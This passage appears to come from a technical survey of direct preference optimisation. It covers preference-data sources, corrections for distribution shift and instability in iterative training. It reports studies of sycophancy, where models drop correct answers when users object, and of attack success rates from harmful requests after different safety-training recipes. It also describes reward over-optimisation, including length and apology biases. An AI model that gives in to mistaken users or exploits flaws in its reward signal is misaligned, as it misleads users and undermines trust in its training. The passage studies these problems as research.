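Developers have used the method at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes an early attempt to improve the preference data with better generators, which brought no gain. The developers think the models were all so good that chosen and rejected answers no longer differed enough. For the final data, they combined pairs from a strong and a weak model with pairs that a judge had selected for contrast, and found that the two kinds of pairs improved different skills. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*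 (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for the 7B model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

The ratio in the formula covers every difference between the two generators, including unwanted ones. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct factual answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Training only on the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

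Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none of those showed a model giving in to a mistaken user. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the student gave in. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the student's rate by less than half as much.

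Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of generators also teaches style in place of quality. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of one generator's answers and p_r of the other's. A classifier that sees only this feature can then identify the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

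Suppose every chosen answer comes from a model that uses bullet points in 60% of its answers, and every rejected answer from one that uses them in 20%. Guessing from bullet points alone then identifies the chosen answer 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs does not lower that accuracy. If a judge instead picks from a large pool, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes on the rejected side, which weakens the cue. The cue disappears only if bullet points are unrelated to quality.

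In their experiments, a dataset with many generators and a judge raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points. Answers to the same prompts from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other students showed a similar gap, and adding generators without a judge closed part of it for most of the students tested. These results contradict those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of the OLMo 2 preference data with a single Qwen pair on OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different generators, student sizes and versions of the DPO loss, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

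### Safety training

The largest effects of data source appear in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts, using seven recipes for building the preference pairs. On general prompts, the recipes barely differed, and averages over five benchmarks stayed within 2 percentage points for every model.

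With prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the recipes produced very different models. Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers rated 5. The table gives averages over the six models. The last column uses a cruder measure that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase.

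| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, GPT-4o | Range over models | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer | Model's own | 57 | 31–69 | 86 |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55 | 33–69 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 30–66 | 77 |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28 | 3–45 | 63 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | 26 | 4–41 | 74 |
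| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22 | 4–39 | 36 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14 | 1–29 | 54 |

By GPT-4o's ratings, self-generated pairs had the lowest rate on all six models, but on three of them the margin was only two or three requests out of 100. By the keyword measure, the pool of eleven models did better. The three recipes that always use the model's own answer as the rejected one did worst by both measures.

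Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training loss. With GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A low loss is easy to reach when the two answers differ in style. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires Δ to reach about 46, which for two answers of 300 tokens each takes an average change of less than 0.08 in each token's log-probability. By then the pair's weight has fallen to 0.01, so the model can learn little more about safety from it.

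They then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped when the model had generated both. Across models and recipes, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. When it failed, the pairs may have contained too little information about safety.

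The classifier does not show which cue the models used. Wang and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers, removed stray formatting and kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. Attack success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, so none of these features explains the failure.

### Mismatch with the policy or within the pair

Two of the recipes can be compared directly because they use the same chosen answers, the ones that human annotators preferred in the dataset. Attack success averaged 26% when the rejected answers also came from the dataset, and 57% when the model wrote them itself. Using the model's own answers brought the data closer to the model but made the outcome much worse, so mismatch with the model cannot be the reason. The change did increase the mismatch within each pair, since only the chosen answer still came from outside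 the model.

Wrong labels could have contributed. A recipe that always rejects the model's own answer will reject it even when it is a sound refusal. If GPT-4o also refused, the pair contains two refusals, and Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates collapse with such pairs. The recipes in which a reward model or a person compared the two answers don't automatically reject the model's own answer, and all of them did much better. Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. These would separate the effect of bad labels from that of stylistic cues, but the full safety results don't include them.

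Self-generated pairs still have some advantage, averaging 14% against 26% for the dataset's own pairs. This may be because the dataset's pairs don't match the policy, but it could also be due to the change from human labels to a reward model, or to the quality of the answers.

The effect of using another model's answers is easier to isolate when that model wrote both answers in each pair. On general tasks, training on such pairs scored within 0.2 points of training on the model's own pairs in Zhang and colleagues' multilingual runs and in Zephyr's first round, but 4 points lower in Zephyr's second. Neither study tested safety.

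Wang and colleagues used one learning rate, one β and three passes over the data for every recipe. Their optimiser, RMSProp, enlarges small gradients, so the weights can keep moving after the loss has almost vanished. A model trained on easily separable pairs might therefore depend heavily on when training stops, even if it wrote half of the answers itself.

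## Methods that correct for the mismatch

Several methods reduce distribution shift, or its effects, without collecting new preference labels, and each can also test premise 3. If the shift causes the sensitivity, a method that removes only the shift should narrow the spread of results across hyperparameters, stopping points and seeds, and narrow it more on external data than on data the model generated. The useful evidence comes from the few studies that followed training over several passes or repeated it with several seeds.

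### Fine-tuning on the chosen answers

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on the chosen answers before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for public datasets. The fine-tuned model then serves as both the starting policy and the reference model.

The fine-tuned model should serve as both the starting policy and the reference for DPO. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 30 and that of the rejected one by 10, but the reference model is left unchanged. The difference between these gains, Δ, is then 20 before DPO begins, and at β = 0.1 the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. DPO would also measure the policy's distance from a model that rarely writes such answers. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference resets Δ to zero and anchors the policy near the data.

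If fine-tuning on the chosen answers reproduced their distribution exactly, any later movement away from the reference model would make those answers less probable on average. Such fine-tuning also raises the probability of rejected answers less than that of chosen ones, so Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned on both to weaken the squeezing effect.

The remedy is a weak test of whether the mismatch causes the sensitivity, because it also changes the quality of the starting model. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, it allowed SimPO to improve the model in one setting where no run had done so without it. However, they published only the best run of each grid, so the remedy's effect on the spread of results across runs is unknown.

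### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the same answers but changes how much each pair counts. If a distribution μ produced the answers, the average of any quantity f over the policy's own answers equals a weighted average over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,f(y)\Big]$$

For two answers drawn independently, the pair's weight is the product of their ratios. In the four-answer example, suppose another model writes each answer a quarter of the time, and its dataset contains two pairs.

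| Pair | Probability under the policy | Probability under the other model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.228 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 3.6 |
| C over D | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.0016 |

DPO treats the pair of common answers and the pair of rare ones alike. With weighting, the common pair counts about 2,300 times as much, so the policy learns almost entirely from that pair. Weighting also cannot supply answers missing from the dataset, so it does not repair poor coverage.

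The weights vary widely for long answers because the ratios multiply over tokens. If the policy gives every token a probability 10% higher than μ does, a pair of 100-token answers gets a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and would dominate its batch. Exact importance weighting could therefore make training more dependent on the order of the data, so practical methods have to limit the weights.

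### WPO

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives its weights from a thought experiment. In it, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and a filter keeps the pair only if the preference dataset contains it. The remaining pairs occur in proportion to π(y_w)π(y_l), so weighting each existing pair by that product has the same effect without any sampling. The formula doesn't need μ, which is convenient for datasets whose answers come from many models.

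The product would still be tiny and erratic for long answers, so WPO uses the average log-probability per token. At the typical token probabilities Yan and colleagues measured, a pair of Baichuan2-33B's own solutions would get a weight of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and an external pair 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, a ratio of about 6. Without this averaging, the ratio for 100-token solutions would exceed 10⁷⁸. WPO therefore only mildly favors pairs the model is more likely to generate, and it no longer gives an unbiased estimate of on-policy training.

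A further adjustment allows for the policy's confidence. Some prompts have many reasonable continuations, and there even the policy's own answers consist of fairly improbable tokens. WPO divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

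If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divisor is 0.38. This adjustment gives the policy's own answers weights near 1 for any prompt. On a Mistral model trained on external pairs, the length-controlled win rate was 20.6 with DPO, 22.0 with the unadjusted weights and 24.4 with the adjusted ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting pairs by the probability of only one of the two answers. Using only the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as full WPO, while using only the chosen answer's always did worse than full WPO and in most settings worse than DPO. They conclude that making the rejected answer on-policy explains most of the gain. The squeezing effect would predict this result. WPO also recomputes its weights from the current policy, so it pushes a rejected answer down less as training makes that answer rare.

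This doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' safety results, where recipes that always rejected the model's own answer did worst. WPO picks out existing pairs whose rejected answer the policy might have written, rather than writing new rejected answers, so authorship doesn't become a cue for telling the two answers apart.

The clearest evidence on sensitivity comes from longer training. Over five passes through UltraFeedback, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's stayed steady with the same hyperparameters. WPO's scores were also higher than DPO's best. So the correction made performance less dependent on when training stopped, at least for this Mistral model. Zhou and colleagues don't report a sweep of β or the learning rate.

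The choice of loss mattered about as much as the weights. On the same external pairs, Zhou and colleagues report 25.0 for unweighted IPO, slightly above weighted DPO, and 29.4 for weighted IPO. Weighting also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K mathematics test, from 75.1 with DPO to 66.7 with WPO, when the model trained on a mixture of its own and GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

### IS-DAAs

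Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from the way DPO holds the policy near the reference model. For small Δ, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

The squared term acts as the penalty. If the answers come from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient is proportional to that of KL(π‖π_ref), the penalty in the original objective. If they come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference.

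Nguyen and colleagues split the second gradient into two parts and point out that one part pushes down the probability of every answer in the data, more strongly as the policy drifts. But the other part can offset this push. If the log-probabilities of all the answers in the data fall by the same amount, Δ does not change and the squared term has no effect. The calculation therefore shows that the penalty does not counteract a shift towards unseen answers, which is premise 2, but it does not show that the penalty causes one.

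Their remedy, IS-DAAs, applies importance weights to direct alignment algorithms such as DPO and IPO. It takes the reference model as the source of the answers and caps the weight at ε:

$$w = \min\Big(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\Big)$$

(The published formula takes a maximum here, but the text describes a cap.) The cap limits the variance of the weights but adds some bias. The best value of log ε was 1.0, so no pair could count more than 2.7 times as much as it did at the start.

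IS-DAAs gives every pair a weight of 1 when training begins, because the policy is still a copy of the reference model. A pair of external answers that the policy would almost never write therefore counts in full. The method corrects for the policy's movement since the start of training, but not for differences between the policy and the source of the answers. WPO gives less weight to answers the policy is unlikely to write, starting with the first update.

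The weights have no lower limit, which matters more than the cap once likelihood displacement begins. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 3 and the rejected one's by 7. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the pair's weight σ(−βΔ) falls only from 0.5 to 0.40, but the importance weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. Nguyen and colleagues saw the average ratio fall during training and compare the effect to early stopping.

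The experiments with this method covered more varied settings than most, training Llama-3.2-3B on summaries for two passes with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and three seeds. A separate reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO, the DPO version of the method, kept improving or levelled off, and it had the highest average win rate across the values of β. It stayed closer to the reference model than the other methods did at β = 0.01 and moved further from it at β = 0.1, so β had less influence on its distance from the reference model.

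Of all the corrections, IS-DPO comes closest to the result premise 3 predicts. But χ-PO also avoided over-optimisation at β = 0.01, and it trains on the same pairs without reweighting them, adding a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. A better penalty can therefore provide some of the benefit of correcting for distribution shift. IS-DPO also adds a hyperparameter, ε, which affected both the win rate and the divergence.

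### HyPO

HyPO, from Song and colleagues, follows from their theorem that DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF. It leaves the preference pairs and their weights alone and adds the missing penalty directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each update, the method samples a few answers from the policy and uses log(π/π_ref) on them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which it penalises. The samples need no labels, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities. If the policy starts to favour an answer that appears in no preference pair, the DPO loss may not reflect the change, but the policy will soon sample that answer and the penalty will lower its probability.

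HyPO therefore separates two functions that fresh preference data combine, labelling the policy's current answers and limiting their drift from the reference model. On a summarisation task, limiting drift without new labels reduced the divergence of Pythia-1.4B from 45 to 27 and that of Pythia-2.8B from 69 to 49, and it raised both models' win rates. Over five passes through the data, HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference than DPO did. Song and colleagues plot the divergence for those longer runs but not the win rate, so they don't show whether quality depends less on when training stops.

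In a chat experiment, HyPO scored 30.7 and DPO scored 28.4. HyPO's penalty in that experiment also included answer length, so the gain may not come from the divergence term. Sampling lengthened the HyPO run from 3 hours to 18. For each task, the runs used one value each of β, λ and the learning rate.

### Spread over seeds

All three methods were tested in repeated runs. The table gives mean win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets. The WPO rows show length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. "Mixed" pairs combine the model's own answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. For the IS-DPO row, GPT-4 judged the answers on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

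| Method | Model and data | Seeds | DPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | Mistral 7B, external pairs | 5 | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
| WPO | Llama 3 8B, external pairs | 5 | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| WPO | Mistral 7B, mixed pairs | 5 | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| WPO | Llama 3 8B, mixed pairs | 5 | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |
| IS-DPO | Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 3 | 71.1 (0.6) | 74.0 (0.9) |
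| HyPO | Pythia 1.4B, summaries | 3 | 42.2 (2.5) | 46.4 (2.4) |
| HyPO | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 3 | 44.4 (0.4) | 50.5 (1.9) |

The correction raised the mean in every row and the standard deviation in all but one. With so few runs, none of the increases is significant on its own. But premise 3 predicts a decrease in the standard deviation, and the results in the first two rows rule out, at the 95% level, that WPO halved it.

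DPO's results suggest the same conclusion. With external pairs, their standard deviation was 0.7 for one model and 0.5 for the other. With mixed pairs, which were closer to the policy, it was 1.2 for both. The mixed dataset was also smaller, which could have made those runs noisier.

### Preference distillation

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, question whether fresh answers are the main advantage of iterative training. Iterative DPO also uses a separate preference model to label its new answers, while offline DPO learns preferences only through the policy's log-ratios. This model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and learns from the same pairs, but in their tests it was better than the log-ratios at picking the best and worst of several answers.

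Their method, DP3O, keeps the offline answers and changes the labels. It first fits a preference model to the dataset, which gives each pair a probability p̂ that the chosen answer is really better. It then mixes this with the original label to get a target t = α + (1 − α)p̂, and trains with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,t\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + (1-t)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big]$$

With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as Δ grows. With t = 0.8 and β = 0.05, the loss is lowest at Δ = ln(4)/0.05, or about 28, and beyond that point the update lowers Δ. Soft labels thus give each pair a finite target for Δ, much as IPO does.

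Using preference probabilities as targets also makes the loss depend less on chance in the labels. Suppose judges prefer one answer 80% of the time and the policy has learnt that probability. With a single recorded judgement, the pair's loss is 0.22 in four datasets out of five and 1.61 in the fifth. With the true probability as the target, it is always 0.50. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which concerns how stable the loss is from one set of labels to another and does not address who wrote the answers.

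In a controlled experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and a larger reward model provided both the labels and the final scores. Win rates are averaged over two opponents, the starting model and the dataset's chosen answers.

| Training | Answers | Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | Original | 63.3 |
| DP3O | Fixed | Soft, from the preference model | 68.0 |
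| Iterative DPO | Refreshed | From the policy's own log-ratios | 66.8 |
| Iterative DPO | Refreshed | From the preference model | 72.7 |
| Iterative DP3O | Refreshed | Soft, from the preference model | 74.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but here it closed only half of the gap. Iterative DPO with fresh answers labeled by the policy itself scored 3.5 points higher than offline DPO, and using the separate preference model to label the answers added another 5.9. Much of the benefit credited to fresh answers in other studies may therefore come from the labels. This does not apply to Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, which kept the labels the same and changed only their order.

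Refreshing the answers hurt performance when the labels were poor. After the experimenters flipped 45% of the original labels, offline DPO scored 37.6 and DP3O 39.9, while iterative DPO fell to 11.3 by its third round.

The gain from soft labels may not generalize. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, a similar loss scored below DPO on fixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that every value of α below 1 that they tested beat ordinary DPO, but they don't report how much their win rates vary across seeds or values of β. DP3O is evidence about what causes the gap in scores, but not about sensitivity.

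### Adapting β to the data

Other methods leave the answers, their weights and their labels unchanged and adjust the hyperparameter β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first show in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the pairs. They trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. One kept the original answers, which tend to be similar in quality. The other replaced each rejected answer with one from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which widened the quality gap within each pair.

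With the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. With the wider pairs, raising β tended to improve the win rate. The new rejected answers came from a model of the same family as the policy, so under premise 3 the win rate should have depended less on β, but the effect reversed direction instead. As in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, the replacement probably made the two answers easier to tell apart, and a larger β limits how far the policy can move in response to such an easy cue.

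β-DPO turns this into a rule. For each pair it computes the implicit reward gap M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is a baseline value such as 0.1, and then sets β for the whole batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here M̄ is the batch average, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the adjustment (unrelated to the α in DP3O). With α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13 instead of 0.10. A filter also reduces the influence of pairs whose gap is far from the average, because these may be trivial or mislabelled.

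Wu and colleagues report that β-DPO improves results by more than 10% on several model sizes. They adjusted β by batch because a separate β for each pair could make training unstable. ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), sets β for each pair according to how uncertain the policy is when used as a preference model. It outperformed β-DPO, so per-pair adjustment is not unstable in itself. At the same KL divergence, it also performed better than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. β-DPO and ε-DPO both improve scores on unchanged pairs, so a fixed β accounts for part of DPO's shortfall, but better scores don't show whether results are less sensitive to the remaining settings, such as β₀ and α.

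### SimPER and the removal of β

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove β, the margin and the reference model altogether. Their loss is the difference between the typical token probabilities of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -p(y_w) + p(y_l), \qquad p(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The table gives length-controlled win rates. The base models were trained on external pairs from UltraFeedback, and the instruct models were trained on pairs of their own answers.

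| Loss | Mistral 7B base, external | Llama 3 8B base, external | Mistral 7B instruct, own | Llama 3 8B instruct, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 25.2 | 37.8 | 48.5 |

SimPER scored highest in all four settings, even though Xiao and colleagues had tuned the other losses. Its lead over SimPO was larger with the models' own answers (5.7 and 3.8 points) than with external ones (0.9 and 3.2), so its advantage does not seem to depend on a large distribution shift. However, the starting models also differed between the two kinds of data.

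SimPER does not isolate the effect of removing β, because it also gives less weight to answers that are unfamiliar to the model. The gradient of p(y), the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, is p(y) times the gradient of the average log-probability. An answer with p(y) = 0.25 therefore gets about a third of the weight of one at 0.70. WPO uses the same p(y) as its unadjusted weight. For the same reason, SimPER stops lowering the probability of rejected answers once they become improbable.

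Training can still be sensitive when the loss has no hyperparameters. DPO's loss would also have nothing to tune if β were fixed at 0.1. SimPER still needs a learning rate and a stopping point, and the scores above are single figures with no spread over seeds. Xiao and colleagues show that SimPO's MT-Bench score varies with its margin, as Liao and colleagues found in their sweeps. But Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's MT-Bench scores for identical answers could differ by up to 0.1, so small differences on that test mean little.

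DPO baselines differ between studies by more than many of these gains. For a Mistral 7B base model trained on UltraFeedback, Xiao and colleagues report a DPO win rate of 15.1, while Zhou and colleagues report 20.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five seeds. Both followed the Zephyr training recipe. The 5.5-point difference is larger than WPO's improvement on that model, and using the higher baseline reduces SimPO's lead over DPO from 6.4 points to 0.9. The source of the answers cannot explain the difference, because both studies used the same preference data.

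## Instability in iterative and online training

Training on answers sampled from the current policy brings the data close to that policy, but it also creates a feedback loop. A wrong label in a fixed dataset affects one pair, whereas in iterative or online training it can also change which answers the policy writes next, and so the data for every later update.

### A judge trained on older answers

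New answers need new labels, and in most studies these come from a reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs, so distribution shift also affects the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the problem formally. If a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which answers it learns from. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is typically the best available only for the first update, and more data from the starting policy does not fix this later.

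Suppose an answer's true quality is −(L − 4)², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. Trained on answers spread evenly around 200 words, it predicts that every extra hundred words adds 4 points. Once the policy's answers average 600 words, an extra hundred lowers true quality by about 4 points, but the reward model still raises the score by 4.

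*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This pushed the policy towards apologising, and the run collapsed.

The choice of reference model affects how far such an error spreads. Suppose the starting policy apologises in 1% of its answers and the reward model overrates apologies by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an apology by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the rate to 60%. If the reference model is frozen, the optimum stays at 60% in later rounds. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the second round multiplies the odds by 148 again and the rate reaches 99.6%.

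One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small Pythia policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided labels in place of human judges, and a much smaller reward model was trained on those labels in each round. The policy was then trained on the smaller model's scores with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method. Almost every configuration was run with eight random seeds, far more than usual.

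Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the small reward model came closer to the large one. For most configurations the gains levelled off after three rounds, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. The reward model did much better when it was trained on the pairs from every round so far, including answers the policy no longer wrote, than when it was trained on the latest pairs alone.

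The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model each time was robust but lost the progress of earlier rounds. Runs that continued from later policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead updates the reward model on pairs that compare the policy's answers before and after an update. These pairs are meant to track changes in the policy, while pairs from the first round mainly keep the reward model from forgetting what it learned earlier. The policy's answers thus influence the reward model that will score its later answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) therefore treats the two models as players in a game.

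### Longer and more similar answers

Many judges are biased toward long answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, measured the effect of this bias in an early study of iterative DPO. They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for a single pass on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM labelling both external answers and the model's own. Training on the model's own answers raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.4 to 25.2, but the length-controlled rate only from 20.8 to 23.7. The trained model's answers were 35% longer, so most of the apparent gain came from length.

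They then kept the total number of pairs constant and varied the number of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave higher peak scores and steadier training, as premise 4 implies, but answers also grew much longer over the rounds. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of hyperparameters was crucial in iterative training, as Meng and colleagues had found for offline methods.

Differences between the pairs may explain the growth in length. Mistral assigned a typical probability of about 0.76 to tokens in its own answers, both chosen and rejected. The probability was 0.32 for chosen external answers and 0.15 for rejected ones, which further supports premise 1. The two answers in a self-generated pair were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for external pairs. Shen and colleagues suspect that such pairs are hard for a reward model to rank, and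 that forcing the policy to separate them leads to long, uninformative answers. Pairs of similar answers also caused the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed. Using the model's own answers can therefore cause some of the same harm that, according to premise 2, comes from external ones.

Their loss, AIPO, adds two terms to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \alpha\beta\, s_{\text{ref}}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

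Here s_ref is the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model minus the rejected answer's. The α term raises the target margin when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and lowers it when the reverse is true. The λ term helps keep the chosen answer's probability high.

The agreement term also gives less weight to pairs whose chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, because longer answers usually have lower total probability. Suppose the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer and both answers have a typical token probability of 0.76. Then s_ref is about −54. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the pair starts with a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer were 200 tokens shorter, the weight would be 0.57.

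With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2, compared with 38.8 for SPPO, another iterative method, and AIPO's answers were slightly shorter. With Mistral 7B, AIPO led by only 1.1 points and its answers were longer. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, but in iterative training it produced much longer answers than the other losses. A correction for length that works on fixed preference pairs can therefore fail when the model being trained generates the answers in those pairs.

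Fresh pairs become less useful as the policy's answers lose diversity. If a policy gives two kinds of answer equally often, half of its sampled pairs contain both kinds, but if it gives one kind 95% of the time, fewer than one pair in ten does. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall in all their refreshed mathematics runs. Wolf and colleagues warn that continuing from the latest policy can lead to entropy collapse, after which more rounds bring no improvement.

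### Errors carried from one round to the next

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how wrong labels affect Llama-3.2-3B over three rounds of DPO, each using the previous policy as the reference model. After the first round, the policy wrote the answers and a reward model ranked them. In every round, they randomly flipped a fixed share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The last column shows results with their remedy, a merged reference model.

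| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Fu and Xue attribute the declines to noise that accumulates over the rounds. The declines in the bottom two rows can be explained without accumulation. With half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information, and with 70% flipped, most of them are wrong, so every round should make the model worse.

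The rows with 10% and 30% of labels flipped are a better test, because most of the reward model's rankings are unchanged. If a judge prefers one answer 80% of the time, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers this only to 74%. Another round of training should still help, but the win rate fell by about 2 points in both rows in round 3. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these two falls are weak evidence. The evidence is stronger on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rate with 10% of labels flipped fell from 57.4 to 51.1, nearly back to where training began.

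The decline does not look like ordinary over-optimisation. The reward model that ranked the answers also scored the final models, and the average score it gave them fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in round 3. If the policy had been exploiting the reward model, that score should have kept rising.

Fu and Xue build the merged reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. Merging added 8.7 points in round 3 with 10% of labels flipped, but it also added 6.9 points with none flipped, so it must do more than limit the effect of wrong labels. It may also help by holding the policy closer to its earlier versions. Earlier experiments found that refreshing the reference model helped, which suggests that the best reference lies between the starting model and the latest policy.

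Merging adds a hyperparameter, absent from offline training, that controls how evenly the average spreads over the earlier policies. Across six values of this hyperparameter, the win rate ranged from 63.0 to 68.4, with margins of error of at most 0.7.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

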